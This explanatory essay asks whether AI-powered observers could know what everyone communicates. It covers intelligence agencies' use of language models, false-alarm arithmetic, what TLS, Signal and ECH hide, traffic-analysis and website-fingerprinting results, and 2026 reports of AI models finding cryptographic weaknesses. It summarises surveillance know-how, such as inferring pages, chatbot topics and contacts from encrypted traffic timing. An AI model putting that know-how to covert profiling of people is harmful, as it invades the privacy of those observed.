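Schneier argues that language models let an eavesdropper ask new kinds of questions as well as read more. Investigators can already search stored location data for past events, for example by listing every pair of phones that approached each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later moving apart. If conversations were searchable too, investigators could ask who had discussed a subject in the past month, or whether anyone had told a particular person to act as they did. Software could look for the leaders of a secret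 organization by finding people who give similar instructions to a group, then tracing those instructions as the group passes them on.

Schneier concedes that the tools miss important things and make mistakes, but replies that people do too, and that software improves quickly and anyone can run millions of copies. His conclusion that "you can know everything about what everybody is talking about" goes further than the argument about labor, because it also requires all the talk to be stored. He expects microphones to capture some of what is missing, and says that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa already listen all the time, though the companies do not yet save the conversations.

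### What intelligence agencies do with language models

Intelligence agencies automated some of this work long before modern language models. The Snowden documents showed that the NSA and GCHQ had cooperated since the early 2000s on software that transcribes speech, translates it and identifies the speaker, according to about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?*. The NSA spent $34 million on this kind of language research in 2012. These tools made huge numbers of calls searchable, but they mostly matched words and voices, and analysts still had to work out what a conversation meant.

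Officials have said publicly that they want newer models to do more of that. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026 that "volume has always been a problem" and that the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more". He expected analysts to soon use such tools for work that now takes days or weeks. His remarks don't establish how much intercepted material any model had read. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that it wants access to all models and intends them to assist its analysts, not replace them, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, has also made deals to run commercial language models on its classified networks,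 according to Just Security.

In 2024, the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 wrote that their agencies were already using AI for tasks from summarizing to helping "identify key information in a sea of data". *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 study by the campaign group Privacy International, quotes this statement and examines how British agencies use the technology. It concludes that agencies "appear" to be using AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the software can "likely" analyze sentiment, map relationships and pick out targets. Privacy International drew on leaks, procurement notices and public statements, and acknowledges that it also relied on assumptions based on how other countries use AI and what the tools can do. The study is good evidence that British agencies use AI, but much weaker evidence that a language model reads whatever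 GCHQ collects from the cables it taps.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center points out in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) that NSA analysts searching Section 702 data for an American's messages have to type in a name, email address or other identifier, which the system logs. A language model can search by meaning instead. Asked who is organizing a protest, it could find someone who never used the word "protest", without an analyst typing that person's name. It might also identify an American whose name an agency had removed from a report. Patel is reasoning from the general abilities of language models and does not claim to have evidence that the NSA runs such searches. The government has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether it does.

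The public record shows that the agencies hold large amounts of readable communications, have used older language software on them for two decades, and are acquiring modern models. It is reasonable to infer that they already use those models to read bulk intercepts, but nobody has documented this in any detail.

### False alarms

Critics of mass surveillance have long argued that it fails at its main official purpose, finding a few dangerous people in a large population. Suppose an agency is looking for 1,000 plotters among a billion people. Its software correctly flags 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will find 990 of the plotters, and it will also flag about a million innocent people:

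0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000.

Only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a plotter. The software is very accurate by ordinary standards, but innocent people outnumber plotters so heavily that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms for each plotter it finds. For half the flagged people to be plotters, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

The objection applies only to rare things. Suppose one person in ten is thinking of changing jobs, and the same software looks for them. It will correctly flag 99 million people and wrongly flag 900,000, so more than 99 percent of its alarms will be right. Many of the facts needed for near-total knowledge of an economy are similarly common.

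Even for rare things, a better reader can check each alarm against more context. If a first pass flagged a message about a bomb, a second could read the sender's messages for the whole year and find that the sender writes thrillers. If a year of someone's correspondence comes to 200,000 tokens, rereading all million suspects would cost $400,000 at the higher price, far less than having people investigate them. If each further check had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, the second would leave 980 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people, and a third would leave 970 plotters and perhaps one innocent person.

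The mistakes would not be independent, though, because all three checks read the same person's records, and whatever misled the first may mislead the others. Some people joke about violence with their friends for years, and others do secret work for legitimate reasons. If a tenth of the million false alarms came from people whose whole correspondence looked suspicious, no amount of rereading would remove those 100,000 false alarms. Extra context helps only if it distinguishes the innocent from the guilty, and sometimes the only difference is an intention that nobody wrote down. The checks also cannot find the ten plotters whom the first pass missed.

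How much these errors matter depends on how the observer uses the list. A police force that arrested a million innocent people would do terrible harm and overwhelm the courts. But a system that used the list only to choose whom to watch would have narrowed a billion candidates to a million while keeping almost everyone it was looking for, and it would have the capacity to go on watching them all.

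But nobody could be sure that the error rates were really 99 percent and 0.1 percent. Patel observes that if a model flags someone who never attacks, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something prevented the attack. If the model fails to flag someone who does attack, it may have missed a sign, or there may have been no sign to find. A more intelligent system would have the same problem, because it too would need known outcomes to test its judgments against. It could practice on questions whose answers come later, such as whether a company that seemed to be preparing layoffs went on to announce them, but doing well on those would not show how often it was wrong about people who might be planning violence.

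## What does encryption hide, and what does it leave visible?

Machine reading helps an observer only if the text is readable, and most web traffic is now encrypted. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2015, 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. By about 2020 the share was 95 to 99 percent, and it has hardly changed since. But encryption leaves some facts about each exchange visible, and an observer can infer a good deal from them.

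### One visit to a website

Suppose a woman at home opens a page about kidney transplants on a hospital's website. Her browser first asks a directory server, part of the domain name system (DNS), for the site's numerical address. It then contacts the hospital's server, and the two set up a connection using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic. The table follows the steps in Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, the 2026 text of the standard for TLS 1.3, the current version.

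| Step | What happens | What an observer on the line sees |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | The browser asks for the site's address | The site's name, unless the browser encrypts its lookups |
| Browser's greeting | The browser sends its half of a key exchange, the encryption methods it supports and the name of the site | All of it |
| Server's greeting | The server chooses a method and sends its half of the key exchange | All of it |
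| Proof of identity | The server sends a certificate and a signature | Encrypted data, and how much of it |
| The visit | The browser requests the page, and the server sends text and pictures | The size, timing and direction of encrypted data |

The two greetings complete a key exchange like the one with the numbers 5 and 23, and both sides encrypt everything they send after that. The observer knows that someone at the woman's address visited the hospital's site, but it cannot see which page she opened or what she typed.

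A key exchange alone would not show whose server the browser had reached. Someone who controlled a router could agree on one key with the woman and another with the hospital, pass the data between them and read it all. The certificate prevents this. A company that browsers trust issues it to confirm that a particular public key belongs to the hospital's domain. The server then signs a record of the whole exchange with the matching private key, which an impostor would not have.

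An impostor could try to get a false certificate. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, and issued a false certificate for Google. Someone used it to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. A user noticed a warning in Chrome, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. This kind of interception alters the connection, so it is not passive monitoring. The more people it targets, the more likely one of them is to notice.

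### Recorded traffic and stolen keys

Older versions of TLS let a browser generate a secret, encrypt it with the server's long-term public key and send it. An observer could record such traffic for years and decrypt all of it after obtaining the server's private key. In 2013 the FBI obtained a court order for the private key of Lavabit, the email service Snowden used. The key could have exposed the connections of all its roughly 400,000 customers, and the founder shut the service down as he handed it over.

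TLS 1.3 dropped that method. Each side now creates a new secret number for each connection and erases it afterward, and the server uses its long-term key only for signing. A thief who takes the long-term key can impersonate the hospital from then on, but cannot unlock sessions recorded earlier. Because of this property, called forward secrecy, an observer with a huge archive would need the temporary keys for each session to decrypt it, and those keys exist only briefly and only on the computers at either end.

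Forward secrecy fails if either side doesn't erase its secrets, as Rescorla points out. A browser returning to a recently visited site can also save time by reusing a secret from the last visit to send data with its first message, but that early data lacks full forward secrecy.

It also gives no protection against someone who can solve the mathematics of the key exchange, because the recorded traffic includes both halves of the exchange. This became more pressing in December 2026. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reads new NSA advice as a sign that the elliptic curves used in most key exchanges are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". However, officials said there was no immediate threat, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

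### An email and a Signal message

TLS is transport encryption, so it protects data only between a user and a server. Suppose the woman uses Gmail to tell her brother about her diagnosis, and he has a Microsoft account. Her laptop encrypts the email and sends it to Google, which decrypts it, checks it for viruses and stores a copy. Google then sends the email over a new encrypted connection to Microsoft, which also decrypts and stores it. When her brother opens his inbox, Microsoft encrypts the email again and sends it to his phone. Both companies can read the email, and a court can order either to hand it over.

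An observer of the cables sees much less. It can tell that her laptop contacted Google, and that Google's mail servers exchanged data with Microsoft's. But those servers exchange so many emails that the observer would struggle to pick out hers. The link between two mail systems is the least secure part of the route, because if the receiving server does not offer encryption, many sending servers deliver the email unencrypted rather than not at all.

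If she uses Signal instead, her phone encrypts the message with a key that only her phone and her brother's can work out. Signal's server passes on the encrypted message but cannot read it. The two phones change the key with every message, so someone who steals one key cannot use it to read earlier messages. WhatsApp uses the same method. The message is still readable on both phones, so someone who gets into either phone can bypass the encryption.

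End-to-end encryption limits what a company can reveal about its users only if the company also avoids keeping records. When a US grand jury demanded data on two Signal accounts in 2016, Signal could provide only the date one account was created and the date it last connected. WhatsApp can't read its users' messages either, but it keeps more information about their contacts and activity.

Neither service hides that a phone is using it. Someone watching both phones' traffic could notice that one sends a small packet to Signal and the other receives one a moment later. A single match could be a coincidence, but a long conversation produces many. Alireza Bahramali and colleagues showed in 2020 that an observer who knew when messages appeared in a Telegram group could recognize its members from encrypted traffic. With 15 minutes of traffic, their method was right about 94 percent of the time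 and gave about one false alarm in 1,000.

### What still travels unencrypted

In the third quarter of 2026, 98.86 percent of human requests and 88.26 percent of bot requests to sites on Cloudflare's network used HTTPS, according to company data reported in TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). Much of the unencrypted traffic never crosses the public internet. Thompson and colleagues found that only 84 percent of Chrome page loads on Linux computers used HTTPS, but nearly 97 percent did when they left out private sites, such as a home router's settings page. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked all users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026).

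The figure for China is lower, at about 87 percent of human requests in mid-2026. But Cloudflare sees little of the country's traffic, so this may not reflect Chinese browsing as a whole.

Ordinary phone calls and text messages have much weaker protection. The phone encrypts them only as far as the carrier's network, where the carrier can read or record them. This is why Salt Typhoon could obtain the content of some politicians' communications by breaking into telephone companies.

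Even on an encrypted connection, an observer can see the addresses at both ends and the size and timing of every packet. An address alone may not identify a person, because a family usually shares one and a mobile carrier may put hundreds of customers behind one. To find out who was using an address, the observer needs the carrier's records or some other clue, such as an unencrypted login from the same device.

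### Hiding the name of the site

The browser's greeting includes the site's name because one server may host thousands of sites and uses the name to choose which certificate to send. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which became a standard in March 2026, hides that name. *RFC 9849* describes how the browser encrypts its real greeting and puts it inside an outer one that names only the hosting company. An observer can see that the woman has contacted a server that hosts a million sites, but not which of them she wants.

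This works only if the rest of the connection does not reveal the name. If the browser looks up the hospital's IP address with an unencrypted DNS request, the observer can read the name in that request. If the hospital's site is the only one at that IP address, the address identifies it.

ECH is also much more common in browsers than on servers. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, found ECH on 8.2 percent of 13.4 million domains scanned in February 2025. Cloudflare hosted 99.99 percent of the domains that supported it. About one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day. The researchers also loaded pages from 150,778 ECH-supporting domains in an automated browser. On 5,207 of them, some part of the site, such as its image server, consistently failed to use ECH and so revealed the site's name.

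Relying on one company also makes ECH easier to block. Russia blocks ECH connections to Cloudflare by filtering for the single outer name they share, according to earlier research that Hajda and colleagues cite. Cloudflare also usually decrypts the traffic of the sites it hosts to deliver them, so ECH hides the woman's visit from her internet provider but not from Cloudflare.

### What sizes and timing reveal

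TLS adds only a small, predictable amount to the length of the data it encrypts. If the transplant page has a 41-kilobyte picture and a 212-kilobyte one, and no other page on the site has that combination, an observer who has visited the site can recognize the page by those sizes. This kind of inference is called traffic analysis.

In 2014, Brad Miller and colleagues tested whether encrypted traffic reveals which web page someone is reading. They used more than 6,000 pages from ten encrypted websites, including those of health providers, banks and legal services. Their software learned the traffic pattern of each page and then identified which page a browser had loaded with 89 percent accuracy. Even a wrong guess would often reveal something, because people who read about dialysis and people who read about transplants probably have similar concerns.

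Most later research has tried to identify whole sites visited over Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides the destination address by sending traffic through three relays in turn. This kind of identification is called website fingerprinting, and researchers test it in two settings. In a closed world, the user visits only sites on the observer's list, and the software has to identify which one. In an open world, the user may also visit sites that the software wasn't trained on, and it has to distinguish those from the sites on the list.

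Payap Sirinam and colleagues reported some of the best-known results in 2018. In a closed world, where every visit was to one of 95 sites, their neural network identified the site 98 percent of the time. In an open world, where visits could also be to other sites, it detected 94 percent of the visits to monitored sites, and 99 percent of the visits it flagged were to those sites. But an automated browser made all the visits under controlled conditions, opening one page at a time. People open several tabs at once, and sites change from week to week.

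Real traffic is harder to classify. In 2022, Giovanni Cherubin, Rob Jansen and Carmela Troncoso tested fingerprinting on real Tor users' visits, observed where traffic leaves the network. Accuracy was above 95 percent for five popular sites but fell below 80 percent for 25. The web has hundreds of millions of sites, so over Tor this method works better for checking whether someone visits one of a few chosen sites than for reconstructing everything they read.

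### The topics of chatbot conversations

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an observer could work out what someone was asking a chatbot. A chatbot usually sends its answer while writing it, one or a few tokens at a time. Each packet's size therefore shows roughly how long that piece of text is, and the gaps between packets show how long the model took to produce each piece.

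The researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They put each version to each of 28 models 100 times, and also asked the models 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, and tested it on wordings that were not in its training data. For 17 of the 28 models, the best version of the software scored above 97 percent on a measure that reaches 100 percent when every money-laundering conversation is ranked above every unrelated one. The lowest score was 71 percent, for one of Amazon's models.

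They also projected the results to a setting where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, every conversation the software flagged would be a real target if it was set strictly enough to flag only 5 to 20 percent of the targets.

The test was too small to show that so few false alarms would occur in practice. The projected figures imply that the researchers tested the software on about 2,340 unrelated conversations. If it wrongly flagged none of them, the projection shows no false alarms at all. If it wrongly flagged just one, the projection shows about 4.3 false alarms for each real target. Software that caught half the targets would then be right only about a tenth of the time:

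0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3) ≈ 0.10.

That is the projected result for four of the models when the software has to catch half the targets. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their projections conservatively.

However, an observer can track the same person over many conversations. Suppose the software catches half of all conversations about money laundering and wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in 2,340. Someone who asks about money laundering every week will set it off about 26 times a year, while someone who has 1,000 conversations a year on other subjects will set it off less than once every two years on average. The first person would stand out, unless the second was, say, an accountancy student whose ordinary questions resembled the target and repeatedly set off the software.

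The software also looked for a single topic that the researchers had chosen in advance. To find out what everyone was asking about, an observer would have to train it on thousands of topics and retrain it whenever the companies changed their models. A superintelligence could presumably automate this, and it might also recover some of the text. In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to accurately reconstruct 29 percent of responses from chatbot services that sent one token at a time. But many sentences can fit the same sequence of lengths, and if they are all equally plausible, even a superintelligence could not determine which one was sent.

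### What people's contacts reveal

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, said in 2013 that "metadata absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life". In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University tested a version of this claim using phone logs that 823 volunteers had shared through an app. The logs covered more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages, but not their contents.

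The researchers used free online directories to automatically match about a third of a large sample of phone numbers to a person or business. Some sequences of calls were very revealing. One volunteer received a long call from a cardiology group, spoke briefly to a medical laboratory, took calls from a pharmacy and called a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers inferred that the volunteer had a heart condition, and public information confirmed it.

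The Stanford researchers could not confirm every such guess, and the same calls could have come from someone looking after a sick parent. Metadata also reveals less when people use the same contact for many purposes. A call to a cardiology group suggests a heart problem, but an encrypted connection to Google could be for a search, an email or a map. Because so many services now run on a few large companies' servers, an observer of internet traffic often learns less from an address than the researchers did from a phone number.

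Police have used traffic analysis to identify a Tor user. The German broadcaster NDR reported in September 2024 that investigators had monitored some of the network's relays and used timing to work out which relay a suspect's messaging program used to enter it. A court then ordered the carrier Telefónica to find out which of its customers was connecting to that relay. The Tor Project replied that the suspect had apparently used an outdated program that lacked a defense against this attack. The method can therefore work outside a laboratory, but in this case investigators had chosen their target in advance and needed a carrier's help to identify the suspect.

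### Defenses and their cost

Programs can make traffic less revealing by adding meaningless data, called padding, or by sending packets on a fixed schedule. The table gives results from *Whisper Leak* and from Sirinam and colleagues' study of Tor. The two studies measured success differently, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| Defense | Cost | Attacker's score before and after |
|---|---|---|
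| Random padding in chatbot replies | Extra data with every token | 97.5% → 92.9% |
| Sending chatbot replies five tokens at a time | Text appears in bursts | 98.2% → 94.8% |
| Adding dummy packets to chatbot replies | Two to three times the traffic | 98.1% → 93.3% |
| Adaptive padding on Tor (WTF-PAD) | 64% more traffic, no added delay | 98% → 91% |
| Constant-rate sending on Tor (Tamaraw) | About four times the traffic, and pages take more than three times as long | 98% → 12% |

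The chatbot results come from a model that was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tested, sending replies at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their replies, and the researchers think this padding probably makes the attack impractical for now.

A website's owner can sometimes protect readers well with little extra traffic, because the owner knows which of the site's pages an observer might confuse. Miller and colleagues designed a form of padding that cut their attack's accuracy from 89 to 27 percent and added only 9 percent to the traffic. But the woman reading about transplants has to rely on the site's owner to install such padding.

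Tor makes browsing noticeably slower because it sends each packet through relays that may be in several countries. It protects against an observer who can see only one end of the connection, but its designers never claimed it would protect against someone who could see both. The relays forward packets almost immediately, so the pattern of traffic entering Tor resembles the pattern leaving it. In 2018 Milad Nasr and colleagues matched the two ends with 96 percent accuracy after seeing about 900 packets, less than a megabyte of data.

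Mix networks are designed to resist that stronger observer. Each relay holds messages for a random time and sends them on in a different order. All the messages are the same size, and users' devices send dummy messages when their owners have nothing to send. In Loopix, a design published in 2017, a message takes a few seconds to arrive, which is fast enough for email and most chat but too slow for a phone call.

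Hiding when someone writes a text message takes little extra data. A phone that sent one kilobyte every ten seconds, day and night, would use only about 8.6 megabytes a day, and an observer could not tell when its owner was writing. Each message might wait a few seconds to be sent, and very few people use such a system today. Hiding video calls in the same way, at one megabit per second, would take 10.8 gigabytes a day, more than twice the average internet user's total traffic.

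### What a perfect observer would know

Tor and VPNs would give little protection against an observer that could see every cable and radio link in the world and store and analyze what it saw. Even if it could not decrypt anything, enter any computer or get records from any company, it could see both ends of every connection.

The superintelligence would know when the woman with the diagnosis usually wakes up, which networks she uses at home and at work, and when she travels. It could see which apps she uses and many of the sites she visits. It would probably guess that she was interested in kidney disease, and it could tell from the timing of her messages that she often exchanges messages with one particular phone late at night. It would not know whether she or someone else was ill, what she told her brother, or whether she was frightened. It would have little evidence about anything she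 kept offline.

A firm's traffic would reveal its working hours, its main suppliers of online services and roughly how many people it employed. If its managers began exchanging large files with a law firm, an investment bank and a competitor every weekend, the observer could reasonably suspect a merger. The observer would not know the price, or whether the board intended to accept it. If all four organizations stored their files with the same cloud company, the observer would see four sets of connections to that company, and would have to match uploads to later downloads by size and time to work out who was exchanging files with whom.

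The observer would probably learn least about a careful ministry. Some governments use encryption devices that send a constant stream of data between their buildings, so the traffic looks the same on a quiet Sunday as in a crisis. But ministers and officials also carry ordinary phones. If dozens of them stayed in the office until three in the morning and exchanged messages with officials in a neighboring country, the observer would know that something urgent was happening and who was involved. It could not tell from the traffic whether they were preparing a treaty or an ultimatum.

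## Could a more capable AI break the encryption?

An observer who cannot decrypt traffic has to guess its content from sizes, times and addresses. To read the content, a superintelligence would need the keys. It could look for them by trying every possible key or by finding a mathematical shortcut.

### Why raw computing power is not enough

Most web traffic is protected by the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a symmetric cipher with keys of at least 128 bits. There are 2^128 such keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried 10^18 of them every second would need

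2^128 / 10^18 ≈ 3.4 × 10^20 seconds

to try them all. That is about 10^13 years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. In 2025 the world's Bitcoin-mining computers together performed about 10^21 calculations of a roughly comparable kind each second. At that rate the search would take ten billion years.

A superintelligence might design much faster computers, but each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys to try, so a millionfold speedup offsets only 20 extra bits. Many systems already use 256-bit keys, and trying all of those would take too much energy as well as too much time. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy. A room-temperature computer that erased just one bit per key would need the Sun's entire output for more than 10^22 years to try every 256-bit key.

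A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could search for a 128-bit key in roughly 2^64 steps. But it would have to perform those steps one after another, which would take more than half a million years at a million steps a second. Splitting the search among many quantum computers would speed it up much less than splitting an ordinary search among many ordinary computers does.

### What mathematicians have and have not proved

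Breaking RSA, an older public-key method, means finding the two prime factors of a very large number, and mathematicians have already found much faster ways to do that than trying every candidate. RSA keys therefore have to be long. A typical one has 2,048 bits but is only about as hard to break as a 112-bit symmetric key.

Nobody has proved that AES or the public-key methods in use are safe from faster attacks than those already known. Cryptographers trust these methods because skilled people have tried for decades to break them and failed. That is good evidence of their security, but it doesn't rule out an attack that people haven't found.

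A proof would also have to settle whether P equals NP, one of the best-known questions in mathematics. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Finding a key is a problem in NP, because anyone who has a text and its encrypted form can test a proposed key almost instantly. If P equaled NP, and the method for solving such problems were fast in practice, no cipher with a short, reusable key would be safe. Most researchers believe that P does not equal NP, but the question was still open in early December 2026.

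Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that any particular cipher is secure. It would show that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, but a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key. Factoring and the problems behind elliptic-curve cryptography are probably not among the hardest in NP, so they could be easy even if P and NP differ.

One cipher, the one-time pad, does not depend on any of this. The two sides share a list of random numbers as long as the message and use it only once. Suppose a trader wants to send the word SELL, and the pad begins 5, 20, 2, 17. Moving each letter forward by those amounts, and going back to A after Z, gives XYNC. An eavesdropper who tried every possible pad would find that 5, 20, 2, 17 turns XYNC back into SELL, but 16, 10, 2, 25 turns it into HOLD, and other pads turn it into every other combination of four letters. Since every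 pad was equally likely, the eavesdropper learns only the length of the message, however intelligent it is. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in the 1940s.

The difficulty is delivering the pads. Two ministries could fill a 30-terabyte drive with random numbers, send a copy by courier, and exchange 100 megabytes of text a day for about 800 years. But a browser contacting a shop for the first time can't use a pad, because no courier has delivered a shared copy. People also make mistakes with pads. Soviet agencies reused some of theirs in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages.

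### What AI found between July and November 2026

On July 28 Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found. Claude had already found programming errors in encryption software, but Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes flaws in the algorithms themselves.

The first attack was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a standard, but nobody had deployed it. Signatures do not hide content, so even a complete break of HAWK would not have let anyone read messages.

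The attack recovered a HAWK-256 key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version that the designers published as a challenge, and the attack is not practical against the versions meant for real use. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) says the attack lowers the security of HAWK-512 from 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as little as 81. The designers could restore the lost security with larger keys, but this would reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

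Claude needed about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 worth of computing to develop and check the attack, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). People mostly managed the project and verified calculations. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that Claude extended tools specialists already knew well, and he finds it especially concerning that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. If people overlooked this combination, they have probably overlooked others, and a system that can keep trying combinations is well suited to finding them.

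The second attack was on a shortened form of AES. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often test how many they can break. Claude made an existing attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The improved attack still requires the victim to encrypt an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker, and a passive observer cannot choose any. Aumasson thinks Claude's failure to find a stronger attack may be more significant than the speedup.

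In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT, a puzzle about setting yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The refutation showed that the time grows more slowly, but not that P equals NP.

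The result does not necessarily weaken ciphers such as AES. Anyone can rewrite the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle needs a variable for each intermediate step of the encryption as well as for each bit of the key. If, for illustration, it had 10,000 variables and a new algorithm took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps for n variables, solving it would take about 2^750 steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every key. Researchers have used the refutation to devise slightly faster attacks on some post-quantum methods, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. These attacks run on ordinary computers, and their running time grows only slightly more slowly than exponentially.

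Post-quantum methods exist because Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. NIST has standardized replacements, including ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. The security of both depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both methods use lattices with extra algebraic structure to save space and time.

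On November 30 Anthropic published papers showing that a quantum computer could exploit this structure. For a structured lattice of size n, the number of steps in the new attack grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, which is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected. But at the sizes people use, the number of steps depends heavily on the multiple. ML-KEM uses n = 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8, so the attack would take 256^8 = 2^64 steps if the multiple were 1 and 2^1280 if it were 20. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the weakest version of ML-KEM. At present it is much slower than older attacks, which are themselves impractical.

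Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices that lack the extra structure. The security firm Trail of Bits advised users of the standards to do nothing for now. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, warns that users would run a greater risk by rushing to change their systems and making a mistake. However, CIRG expects improvements soon and does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break.

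### The warnings of December 2026

On December 2 the NSA (2026) told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA and two other US offices said in a joint statement, reported by Otto, that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

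The warning confused many readers because it came two days after the lattice papers, and press reports linked the two. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the mathematics, so correcting the software would not remove them. They were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. They did not name the affected methods or publish the attacks.

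Later reports identified elliptic-curve cryptography. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) summarizes a December 7 *New York Times* article that relied on unnamed sources. The sources said Anthropic had found "a serious mathematical attack" in October and OpenAI had largely replicated it in November. Some said the attack was not merely theoretical and did not need a quantum computer. One said it seemed to affect only a weaker version of the method.

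As of December 8, the public did not know which curves were affected or how many steps an attack would take. A "weaker version" could mean a short, old curve that few systems still use or the 256-bit curves that protect much of the web. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects that the commonly used curves are affected, but he was reasoning only from the NSA's advice.

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) offers another possible clue. On March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate companies' keys that use a 256-bit curve called P-256. Google did not explain its choice, so concluding that P-256 is the weak curve would be speculation. Google may simply have been following the NSA's advice, since it also recommended certificates that meet an older NSA standard, which already required a larger curve.

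The NSA has asked both companies to confine further research of this kind to small teams that work closely with the agency. It is also considering security clearances for people who do such work, according to Reuters reporting cited in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). If the government keeps later discoveries secret, outsiders will find it harder to judge how much of the internet's traffic someone could read.

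### What a partial break would allow

"Broken" can mean anything from a small loss of security to instant decryption. An elliptic-curve key exchange works like the one with the numbers 5 and 23, except that each side uses its secret number to get from a public starting point on a curve to another point. An eavesdropper who sees both points has to work out the secret number. A 256-bit curve has about 2^256 possible secrets, but the best general attack takes only about 2^128 steps. The attack looks for two different calculations that reach the same point, which usually takes about as many tries as the square root of the number of possible secrets.

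The table shows how long it would take to break one key at 10^18 steps a second if someone found a better attack. Every figure below the first row is hypothetical.

| Steps needed | Time for one key |
|---|---|
| 2^128 (best known general attack) | 10^13 years |
| 2^110 | 41 million years |
| 2^100 | 40,000 years |
| 2^85 | 1.2 years |
| 2^70 | 20 minutes |
| 2^60 | About 1 second |

An attack that took 2^100 steps would be a major mathematical result, but it would not let anyone read a single message. At 2^85 steps, a government with an enormous computer could break about one key a year, so it would choose its targets carefully. Forward secrecy gives each visit to a website its own key, so the attacker would not spend a year on one patient's visit to a hospital's site. A connection between two large mail servers might be a better target, because it might carry thousands of emails under one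 key. The signing key of a certificate company could be even more useful, because it would let the attacker impersonate almost any website, though the attacker would have to alter connections and risk discovery.

Reading everyone's traffic would require a far more complete break. If each of the 6.1 billion people online made 1,000 encrypted connections a day, a machine performing 10^18 steps a second could perform only about 14 billion steps (roughly 2^34) per connection. Even if it could break a key in one second, it would break fewer than 90,000 of the six trillion daily connections.

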